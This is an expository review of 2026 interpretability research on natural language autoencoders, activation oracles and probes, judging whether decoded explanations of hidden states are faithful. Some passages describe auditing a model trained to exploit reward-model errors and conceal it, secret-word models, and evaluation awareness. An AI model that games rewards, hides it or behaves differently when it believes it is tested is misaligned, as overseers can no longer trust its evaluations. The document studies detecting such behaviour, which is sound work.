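An oracle can answer only the questions it is given. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither a question nor labelled answers. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after converting it into a more restricted form. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), that form is a passage of text.

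An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V receives a hidden state h in place of a word and writes an explanation z, usually four or five short fragments. The reconstructor R reads only z and tries to produce the original state. It has the model's layers only up to the one that h came from, plus a learned linear map at the end. Training minimises the average squared error

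L = E ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a text sampled from V(h)

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average state. An FVE of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.60 and the reconstructions give 0.18, the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.60 = 0.70.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer can't, because its output is discrete words, which can't be adjusted slightly to see how the error changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning. It writes explanations of a state h, each explanation z earns a reward of −‖h − R(z)‖², and training makes the explanations with higher rewards more likely.

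This objective doesn't require the explanations to be true or even readable. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE rose. Training now begins with a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 reads texts cut off at random points and lists the features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the hidden state at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learns to produce the state from the summary. This alone gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting too far from the style of the summaries, then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

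Part of that increase could come from the reconstructor getting better at interpreting the same information. But the explanations also did better on tests with known answers, such as recovering facts about a user, although one of the gains was only from 83% to 86%. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor mostly relies on what the words mean rather than on a private code.

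An explanation with a high FVE can still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify a state and still be wrong about what the state does. *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that explanations contain many false details about the input text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur over several tokens and put little trust in single claims. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes incomplete and inaccurate explanations as a problem for both activation oracles and NLAs.

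### Editing an explanation

The reconstructor also makes it possible to test an explanation by changing it. Claude Opus 4.6 usually completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", among other edits, and computed

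Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation)

Adding a large enough multiple of Δ to the hidden state removed "rabbit" from the completions. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. It may also have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely.

A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for an odd number, while the system prompt promised a reward for even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation produced a vector that made odd answers much more common, and was more effective than a random vector. The edit didn't specify an answer, so this is better evidence that the explanation described something the model was using. However, the model's original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the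 researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Reading the difference between two models

Training an NLA takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested whether auditors could reuse an NLA on fine-tuned versions of the model it was built for. With light fine-tuning, reconstruction got noticeably worse only in the largest of the four models tested.

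They also wanted to read the difference between a fine-tuned model's state and the original's, which neither model would produce. To test whether an NLA can describe the result of such arithmetic, they added and subtracted the states of single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the word's own position, 80 to 87% of the descriptions named the word that completes the analogy. The subtracted word almost never appeared, so the verbalizer was not just listing every word in the sum.

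For models with a secret word, the differences revealed the word in most cases. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so an auditor can look for the secret before the model generates anything. On the models trained to give harmful advice, NLAs did better than a method without access to the model's internals but worse than the best specialised methods.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set a harder auditing task. They gave an AI agent a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal this. The model's training data included documents about an invented study of those errors. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew that its odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, exploited known errors in reward models. Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing any of the training data, while sparse autoencoders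 didn't reliably help.

The result is useful for auditing, but it doesn't show that everything in the explanations came from the hidden states. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights may have contained information about the fictitious study. The outcome also depended on the layer. Explanations from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, but those from an NLA for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned only the individual habits.

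### Why did Claude answer in Russian?

Anthropic's pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate what decoding into sentences adds. Early training checkpoints sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka.

The model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka", an obvious possible cause, with "champagne". The NLA explanations also referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", where the word can't have affected the states because attention works only backward. The explanations suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user was a non-native speaker of English whose first language was Russian.

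The researchers then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted the language names in the explanations at each point in the text. The language of the eventual reply appeared persistently, long before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not just naming languages at random.

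If a model tries to infer a user's native language from ordinary English, something in its training probably rewarded this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that someone had translated the prompts of some non-English training examples into English but left the replies unchanged. A model does better on such examples if it can guess the user's original language from slight cues. The researchers searched the training data and found examples like this.

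The discovery strongly supports the explanation, but retraining the model without those examples would test more directly whether they caused the behavior. An engineer who saw only the replies might also have thought to look for mismatched languages. The NLA added the timing and the connection to the user, which made a systematic cause more likely than a stray association with vodka.

A probe could have confirmed this idea but probably would not have led the researchers to it. To train one, they would have needed conversations labelled with the native language the model attributed to the user, and they had no reason to collect those labels until they suspected the model was making such an attribution. A probe for the language of the text would have correctly identified English, and one for the language of the coming reply might have predicted Russian without indicating why. A lens might have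 shown the token "Russian", but it would have been unclear whether the token referred to the user, the vodka or the reply.

Someone using an activation oracle would have had to ask it the right question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that asking whether the model thinks the user is Russian would suggest the answer, so a "yes" would be weaker evidence than an unprompted mention.

Once researchers have the hypothesis, a probe is more practical. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every hidden state, which makes it impractical to decode every position in a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. A linear probe needs only one dot product per state, so researchers could run it on every conversation and count how often the model makes the same mistake.

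## Do decoded sentences report the model's state or the decoder's own knowledge?

Suppose a language model reads a passage about the United States. A researcher gives its hidden states to a verbalizer, asks for the country's currency, and gets the answer "dollar". The answer is right, but it could have come about in three ways:

- The model had already recalled "dollar" while reading, and the verbalizer found it in the states.
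- The verbalizer recovered the input text from the states and answered from the text, as any reader could. Researchers call this text inversion.
- The verbalizer recognised only the subject, or guessed from the question, and supplied the fact from its own training.

Researchers usually have the input text and can ask another model about it, so they mainly want decoded sentences to report the model's state. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if inspecting a model's internal states can reveal it but prompting the model cannot.

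A similar concern with probes is that they may have learned their task from the labels. Control tasks test for this, but they would not expose the problem in a verbalizer. A linear probe has no information about currencies until someone trains it on them, whereas a verbalizer is a full language model that had already learned about the dollar before it was given any hidden states. So the useful controls vary what the verbalizer could recall or infer without the states.

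### The same questions without the states

Li and colleagues tested verbalizers on six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both the model under study and the verbalizer. They compared Pan and colleagues' fine-tuned decoder, which reads the states at every position, with Patchscopes, which reads one. As a baseline, they gave the same model the input text and the question, but no hidden states.

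They also tested whether the states contain enough of the text for inversion to work. They trained another copy of Llama on 8.8 million passages to reproduce a text from its layer 15 states, then gave an ordinary Llama the recovered text and the question. The table shows the fraction of correct answers.

| Question | Fine-tuned verbalizer | Patchscopes | Original text only | Recovered text only |
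|---|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fine-tuned verbalizer did no better on average than the model that read only the text. Patchscopes did much worse, even though the scoring favored it. Li and colleagues inserted the state at every layer in turn and counted Patchscopes as correct if any of the outputs contained the right answer. With Ministral-8B, another open model, the averages were 0.61 for the fine-tuned verbalizer, 0.27 for Patchscopes and 0.68 for the model that read only the text.

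The verbalizer's lead on the athlete questions is statistically significant, but it may come from a difference in answer style. Only the first 20 tokens of each answer counted, and the text-only model tended to write longer answers.

Text recovered from the states worked as well as the original text. Li and colleagues also say that inversion always beat verbalization when both read only layer 15, but in their results the fine-tuned verbalizer scored higher on both athlete questions.

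These results show that the questions cannot distinguish the three explanations, but not that the verbalizer used text inversion, because two methods can reach the same average in different ways. Comparing the errors question by question would be more informative. If the verbalizer answered from recovered text, it should mostly miss the questions that the text-only model misses.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses inversion deliberately. It first turns the state into text, then has a separate model answer from that text alone. Anything in the answer that is missing from the recovered text must therefore come from the second model.

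### When the two models know different facts

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country and a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned the target, but not the verbalizer, on biographies of these people and interviews with them.

In the first version of the data, the attributes matched what a reader might guess from each person's name, and the fine-tuned verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target model on the shuffled data, the verbalizer's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned, so it was apparently guessing from the names. In a third version, the names and attributes were made-up words, and neither verbalizer got any answers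 right.

Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on a larger set of made-up facts, and finally paired it with a target model that had not been trained on those facts. The table gives average accuracy over the six attributes.

| Who had learned the invented facts | Fine-tuned verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

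Accuracy depended on what the verbalizer had learned, and whether the target had also learned the facts made no visible difference. A verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge would do well in the first row and no better than chance in the last.

This is strong evidence that these verbalizers can answer from their own knowledge, but weaker evidence that they ignored information available in the states. For the larger set, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the target's states, and it averaged only 25% accuracy on new people. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so random guessing would score at least 10%. The facts may have been hard for any method to read from those states. The verbalizers had also trained on far less varied data than later activation oracles.

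### When the text cannot supply the answer

The secret-word task is a better test of privileged information, because the word appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) used four oracles and 20 copies of each target model, each copy with a different word. Without the hidden states, an oracle's input is the same for all 20 words, so no method could be right more than 5% of the time. With them, the oracles were right 17% to 65% of the time, depending on the oracle and how the researchers obtained the answer.

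*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar result for NLAs. The researchers ran the same text through three fine-tuned copies of a model, and the verbalizer, trained only on the original model, gave a different answer for each. The text and the verbalizer were the same each time, so neither text inversion nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain the differences.

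The secret-word probes discussed earlier may only have identified each copy by a persistent signature, but a verbalizer that was never trained on the copies cannot have learned their signatures. However, researchers trained each copy intensively on a single word, which probably makes that word easier to read than most things an auditor would look for.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for privileged information in an ordinary model, Qwen3-8B. They asked it for a blogger's age group, the period of a piece of prose or the native language of someone writing in English. They gave Qwen either the text or an NLA's explanations of a few of the hidden states Qwen had produced while reading that text. Across 32 phrasings of each question, Qwen almost always did better with the explanations.

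This counts as privileged information under Li and colleagues' definition, since prompting did not elicit it. But Claude Opus 4.8 inferred the same attributes from the text much more accurately than Qwen did, so a more capable model could also get the information from the text. The NLA had trained on a stronger model's summaries and may have learned from them to recognise period or dialect. Training Qwen on the same summaries, with the text as input instead of the hidden states, would test this.

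Early in their work on activation oracles, Bauer and colleagues trained a baseline model on the same task, giving it the text instead of the states. It did about as well as the oracle, although they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence. They also point out that such a baseline starts as a copy of the target model and can recompute the target's states from the text. Equal performance would suggest that the oracle adds little to monitoring, but the oracle could still help researchers find which states contain the information.

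The main controls test different parts of the problem:

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Ask the question without any states | Whether the verbalizer can guess the answer from the question |
| Give a comparably trained model the text | Whether the text is enough |
| Run one text through differently trained targets | Whether the answer depends on the target |
| Take states at the same words after different earlier text | Whether the verbalizer reads more than the nearby words |
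| Choose questions on which target and verbalizer disagree | Whose knowledge the answer reflects |

Li and colleagues propose the last control. If giving the verbalizer the target's states changes its answer to match the target's, the new answer probably comes from those states.

Activation oracles have sometimes failed the test with identical words. In one experiment, a model worked on problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number. An oracle read the states at neutral phrases that occurred in both cases, such as "No, because it's a". It gave the same answer about whether information was missing for 53 of 54 phrases. Bauer and colleagues include a test with identical words in their benchmark and report that their new training methods improved the results significantly.

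### How often are the explanations false?

Even a verbalizer that reads the hidden states can confabulate, meaning that it adds details the states do not support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text in explanations from an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. About 64% of claims about the text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity such as a person or place and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA named a well-known chronicle that the passage never mentioned.

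Claims that also appeared in the explanations of nearby tokens were true more often than claims that appeared only once. Repetition is a useful guide to whether a claim is true, but repeated claims are not independent evidence. Neighboring states are similar, and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it can repeat a mistake.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found higher error rates in the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims. In one source text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of a man whose real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly indicated that the text was about someone's real name, but it called him Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

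The same explanations were still informative. Another language model, given only an explanation and ten possible continuations of the text, picked the real one at least 96% of the time. A continuation about someone's real name is easy to recognise even if the explanation gives the wrong name.

Lek and colleagues count a claim as unsupported if the preceding text neither states nor implies it. Even if the NLA correctly reports that a model plans to end a line with "rabbit", that claim could count as unsupported. The measure is therefore an imperfect guide to how many of the NLA's claims about the model are false.

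The evidence on whether training makes confabulation worse is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing errors became more common as reconstruction improved. Longer training could have improved reconstruction and increased these errors without one causing the other, but better reconstruction did not make the claims more accurate.

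### Why good reconstruction does not make an explanation true

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment showing that the reconstruction objective does little to keep explanations true. The researchers trained two natural language autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one on the usual starting summaries and the other on false statements related to each text, which Claude wrote.

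| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the first stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible statements after the first stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible statements at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start reconstructed the states almost as well as the ordinary NLA, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible, meaning not true of the text. Training also made the ordinary NLA less accurate.

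Part of the explanation may be that Claude's false descriptions nearly always quoted the text's last word correctly, and the reconstructor relies heavily on that word. An NLA that started from only the part of the summary about the end of the text reached 0.67. False statements could also be informative if they vary systematically with the text.

A companion experiment supports this. The researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting summary. Training removed it within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes carries no information about the state and takes up limited space. Training therefore removed useless text but kept false statements that helped reconstruction. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, and the NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate.

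Denamganaï proves a more general point. Suppose a rule f rewrites every explanation in a reversible way, for instance by exchanging the words "French" and "Spanish" throughout. Let the new verbalizer write f(z) wherever the old one wrote z, and let the new reconstructor undo the exchange before it reads the text:

R′(f(z)) = R(f⁻¹(f(z))) = R(z)

The reconstruction and its score are the same, but to a human reader, the explanation now describes a Spanish text as French. In practice, the starting summaries and the penalty for drifting from their style, rather than the reconstruction score, keep words close to their ordinary meanings.

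The loss ‖h − R(z)‖² also compares the reconstruction with only one state. It never presents a true account beside a false one and asks which of them the explanation supports. To test the effect of this, Denamganaï had a model write a true account of each of nearly 200 conversations, along with close rivals that changed one or two claims, such as "copyright" for "trademark". A language model then ranked the accounts using the NLA's explanation. The score is

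gain = (accuracy with the right explanation − accuracy with shuffled explanations) / (1 − accuracy with shuffled explanations)

If the ranking is correct 50% of the time with shuffled explanations and 56% of the time with the right ones, the gain is 12%. The Qwen2.5-7B NLA had this gain, and the gain for Gemma 3 12B was about 25%. Using the transcript instead of the explanation gave gains of 92% to 100%. Explanations were much better for identifying which conversation a state came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. They can therefore help a monitor find the right subject, but they barely help it tell a true account from a similar false one.

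Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues imagine a hidden state that is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The explanation "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities. But if the reconstructor then guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. The same guess without any explanation also has an average error of 2, so the verbalizer gets no extra reward for the explanation.

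*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in an explanation separately instead of scoring the whole text at once. A single score can mislead because a few accurate words can be enough for a good reconstruction, even when the rest of the explanation is false.

### Do successful interventions answer the objection?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence beyond reconstruction. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, Claude's answers changed as predicted, which would have been unlikely if the explanation were unrelated to anything the model used.

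Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words identified a state that affected the answer, but they question whether the explanation described that state correctly. The same edit could work whether the state was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency toward certain outputs. I think this objection is strongest when an auditor wants to know a model's motives.

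The same question arises for evaluation awareness, in which a model represents its situation as a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of it in NLA explanations at 50 random tokens of each response. They found signs in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4%. Steering the model toward a representation of being tested raised the measured rate, and steering it away lowered the rate. More realistic prompts also usually lowered it.

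These checks show that the explanations track something that differs between tests and normal use. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would respond the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested.

### Which answers deserve confidence?

An activation oracle's answers don't indicate uncertainty, so Torrielli and colleagues compared ways to measure its confidence on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples per method and oracle. They tested whether right answers got higher confidence than wrong ones (AUC) and whether the confidence matched the actual success rate (calibration error). For example, if an oracle gives some answers with 80% confidence and 60% of them are right, its calibration error on those answers is 0.2. The table gives the range across the four oracles.

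| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |

The confidence score a decoder writes alongside its answer is useless, and one oracle wrote "100" almost every time. For free-text answers, agreement among samples is the most dependable measure of confidence. Five secret words with known answers are enough to tune how varied the samples should be.

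Scoring a list of candidates works best. Most wrong free-text answers were not among the 20 words, and were often generic words such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of those cases, the oracle still gave the right word the highest score on the list. But scoring a list limits the auditor to fixed answers, as a probe does, so it is no longer open-vocabulary decoding.

Agreement also measures only the oracle's consistency. In the secret-word task, nothing except the hidden states would lead the oracle to favor the right word. But a verbalizer that guesses a person's country from their name could give the same wrong answer 20 times.

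### Can better training reduce confabulation?

Bauer and colleagues' improved oracles, from June 2026, invent fewer details. Inserting the states more strongly raised the oracles' score for avoiding such errors from 79% to 85%, and supplying states from more positions also helped. When asked why a model was about to revise its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last state and 2.10 with the last 50, which was higher than Qwen3-8B scored with the full text. Studies that give an oracle a single state may therefore underestimate it.

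For NLAs, Lek and colleagues changed the reward. Their method, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the hidden state and has the reconstructor use the explanation to remove it. In the example with four directions, a noisy state might lie halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The word "horizontal" then rules out (0, 1), so including it earns a reward. Compared with NLAs the researchers trained in the usual way, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, an open Swiss model. The explanations remained about as useful for most predictions, but most of their claims still lacked support.

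In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly. For the last 50 training steps, a language model compared each explanation with the text and with several continuations the target might write, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. This training made claims about the text substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests.

When this reward was applied throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims, largely by making vaguer ones. For example, one source text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the NLA with the accuracy reward described an academic event at what was "likely" a university.

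The accuracy reward also ignores claims about the model's inner state, because the judge cannot check them. An NLA could learn to describe texts accurately and still be wrong about why a model acted as it did. To test such claims, researchers need cases where they can determine the answer by experimenting on the model.

Bazzani and Mossing built a test from multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint. They ran Qwen3-8B with and without the hint to see whether the hint caused a wrong answer, then asked a judge to infer this from the NLA's explanation. Scores improved during the first 100 training steps, but neither longer training nor any of their changes to the method raised them further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the states may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

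## Which method finds more when both read the same model?

Which method finds more depends largely on what a study counts as a finding. A probe can score well by learning answers from its labels, and a verbalizer by recalling facts that were never in the hidden state. The few studies that run both methods on the same model also score them in different ways, so their designs matter as much as their results.

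### Patchscopes against probes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared the two methods on facts such as a country's currency or a company's chief executive. They ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on short passages that mentioned the subject, and saved the hidden state at the subject's last token. For Patchscopes, they substituted this state for the "x" in a prompt such as "The largest city in x". The state of "States", from "United States", should make the model write "New York City". For the probe, they trained a separate logistic regression at each layer to choose among the answers in its training data.

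Without any training, Patchscopes did significantly better than the probe on six of the twelve tasks and significantly worse on one. The table gives the accuracies on these seven tasks, in percent, averaged over the layers the hidden states came from.

| Task | Probe | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| A company's chief executive | 5.0 | 47.8 |
| A food's country | 5.1 | 63.8 |
| What a tool does | 10.1 | 48.1 |
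| A country's currency | 17.7 | 51.0 |
| The color of a fruit's outside | 35.5 | 71.0 |
| Whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas | 73.8 | 91.9 |
| The category an object belongs to | 65.6 | 54.8 |

The scoring favored Patchscopes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues inserted each state at every layer in turn and counted the method as correct if any of the resulting texts, each up to 20 tokens long, contained the answer, while the probe gave only one answer. If each text had a 5% chance of containing the right answer by luck, at least one of 20 independent texts would contain it 64% of the time. Texts from neighboring layers are similar, so the advantage is smaller, and luck would almost never produce the right chief executive. But there are only a few phases of matter and common colors, so the extra attempts could explain much of the lead on those tasks. Choosing one insertion layer using separate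 examples would make the test fairer.

The probe also had little training data. Six of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, and the probe could never give an answer that was missing from its training data. On seven further tasks, which the main comparison excludes, it scored 0%, while Patchscopes scored between 14% and 68%. One of these tasks was naming a country's capital. If a country is missing from the training data, its capital is normally missing too, so we can't infer from the probe's score what the hidden state contains. The difference in scores does show a practical advantage of open-vocabulary decoding.

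The two methods also test different things. Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept only facts that GPT-J could state when given the subject's name in an ordinary prompt. For decoding to succeed, the hidden state therefore only had to identify the subject, since the model's later layers could supply the fact, whereas the probe had to find the fact in the state itself. The text-only baselines discussed earlier show why a verbalizer naming the correct currency is weak evidence that the first model had recalled it.

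The results by layer fit this explanation. Patchscopes consistently led in the early layers, where the state may identify a country before the model has retrieved anything about it. Nearly all the cases where it did worse were in later layers. The average over all layers also includes layers that nobody would choose for a probe. The significance tests treat each layer as a separate measurement, but neighboring layers contain much of the same information, so the very small p-values overstate the evidence.

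### Which part of a probe affects the answer?

Comparing the methods by their effects on the model's answers is more informative than comparing their accuracy. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues split probes for the unstated concept in two-hop questions into a small part made of Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the small part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, mainly by changing the lens coordinates in later layers.

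The probe's direction should not depend much on any one clue or question, because it came from prompts that hinted at the same concept in different ways and asked different questions about it. Swapping both parts of the direction together would have changed the answer without showing that the small part caused the change.

The remainder accounts for 85 to 90% of the probe's variance, but not necessarily that share of the information about the concept. An average over a limited number of prompts includes noise and accidental features of those prompts. These would mostly end up in the remainder and have no effect when swapped. Testing how well the remainder alone identifies the concept in new prompts would show how much of it is real information that the model hardly uses for the task.

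Gurnee and colleagues found a similar split when the model only had to report a concept. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They built a vector for each concept from the model's state just before it answered a "Tell me about" prompt for that concept, and again separated out the part made of lens directions. This part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance.

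| Direction along which the concept was swapped | New concept among the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| The lens's own token vectors | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector built from them | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |
| The remainder, with the lens coordinates held fixed | 0% |

However, the researchers scaled all these changes to the same size. A part with 6 to 7% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so the scaling made it nearly four times larger relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore shows that lens directions have more effect for their size, but not that they have more effect at their normal strength.

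The model's weights may explain why such a small part can matter so much. In the middle layers, the MLPs amplified the lens's token directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but they amplified the output directions of individual MLP neurons about as much as random ones.

Both experiments concern concepts that the model must report or reason with, so the result may not hold for tasks that a model can do without putting a concept into words. In the experiment that removed the most active lens directions, Sonnet 4.5 still classified sentiment, judged whether sentences were acceptable and found answers in a passage about as well as before, but its scores on analogies, translation and summaries fell well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Since Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, information about sentiment must have survived the removal, probably outside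 the removed directions. The remainder could therefore be the part that matters in a sentiment probe.

This evidence is indirect because the removal skipped any token already among the model's ten most likely outputs, which for a sentiment question may have included "positive" and "negative". The line-wrapping test avoids this problem, since the model broke lines correctly with no number tokens in the readout. Splitting a probe for line length in the same way would directly test whether the remainder controls the line break.

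### How much survives projection onto the vocabulary?

A researcher who reads a lens's top tokens may miss information because the projection discarded it, or because it remains in the token scores without making any relevant word rank high. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *What do your logits know?* by training probes on the scores.

They used three models that accept images as well as text. Each model saw a picture and a question such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", with an instruction to reply in one word. Some pictures were artificial scenes of three to ten simple objects, and others were photographs. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict facts about the picture from four readouts of the model as it was about to answer:

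- the hidden state at the best layer
- the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer
- the model's two highest final scores, normally those for "yes" and "no"
- a larger set of high final scores, with as many numbers as the tuned lens readout (roughly 70 to 80)

The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first four rows are accuracies in percent, and the last is the average error in the number of other objects.

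| Fact about the picture | Baseline | Hidden state | Tuned lens, "yes" and "no" | Two final scores | 70–80 final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color of the object asked about | 12 | 85 | 62 | 14 | 85 |
| Its shape | 33 | 100 | 93 | 37 | 98 |
| Its size | 50 | 89 | 81 | 56 | 81 |
| Whether a photograph includes a person | 50 | 94 | 75 | 50 | 73 |
| Number of other objects (error) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1.78 | 1.27 |

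The two final scores contained little of this information, but the larger set contained much of it. The results for shape and color are partly expected, because the question always named the shape and often the color. But probes could also predict an attribute that the question had not mentioned, though less accurately. The photograph test left out questions about people, yet probes could still tell from the larger set of scores whether a person was present, and were right 73% of the time.

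The probe recovered the size of a sphere from small variations in the scores for "yes" and "no", which nobody could have done by looking at them. It could do this only because it was trained on labelled examples. The vocabulary projection therefore kept much information that its most likely words would not show to a reader. On this measure, a probe finds more than a person reading the same lens output.

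Some of the apparent loss also came from using a linear probe. When the task was to detect whether a person was present, a linear probe was right 94% of the time on hidden states and 75% on tuned lens scores, but a small neural network was right 90% of the time on the same tuned lens scores. The tuned lens may also have been at a disadvantage because Fedzechkina and colleagues fitted it to text and then applied it to questions about images.

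The result matters for privacy because many commercial services reveal the scores of the 20 most likely tokens. With only those scores, the best probes for Qwen predicted the object's size with 67% accuracy and its color with 48%. On two of the tasks, 100 training examples were enough to beat chance, and accuracy levelled off at around 5,000. An outsider could therefore learn something about a user's picture from the scores for an unrelated question. These results don't show that the model used the information to answer. According to Fedzechkina and colleagues, most of these attributes do not in practice change the probability of "yes" or "no".

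### An answer found early and missing at the end

Sometimes a probe finds the correct answer in the hidden states but the model gives a wrong one. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* with prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would score 33%. The models were versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the base models scored close to chance. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama gave each number about equally often.

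Linear probes did much better. At the last token of the word, they predicted the count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, including when the model answered incorrectly. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was above 90% in early layers for the letters within a single token, but consistently below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model must produce its answer. Some of the information seems to be lost, or harder to extract, by that position.

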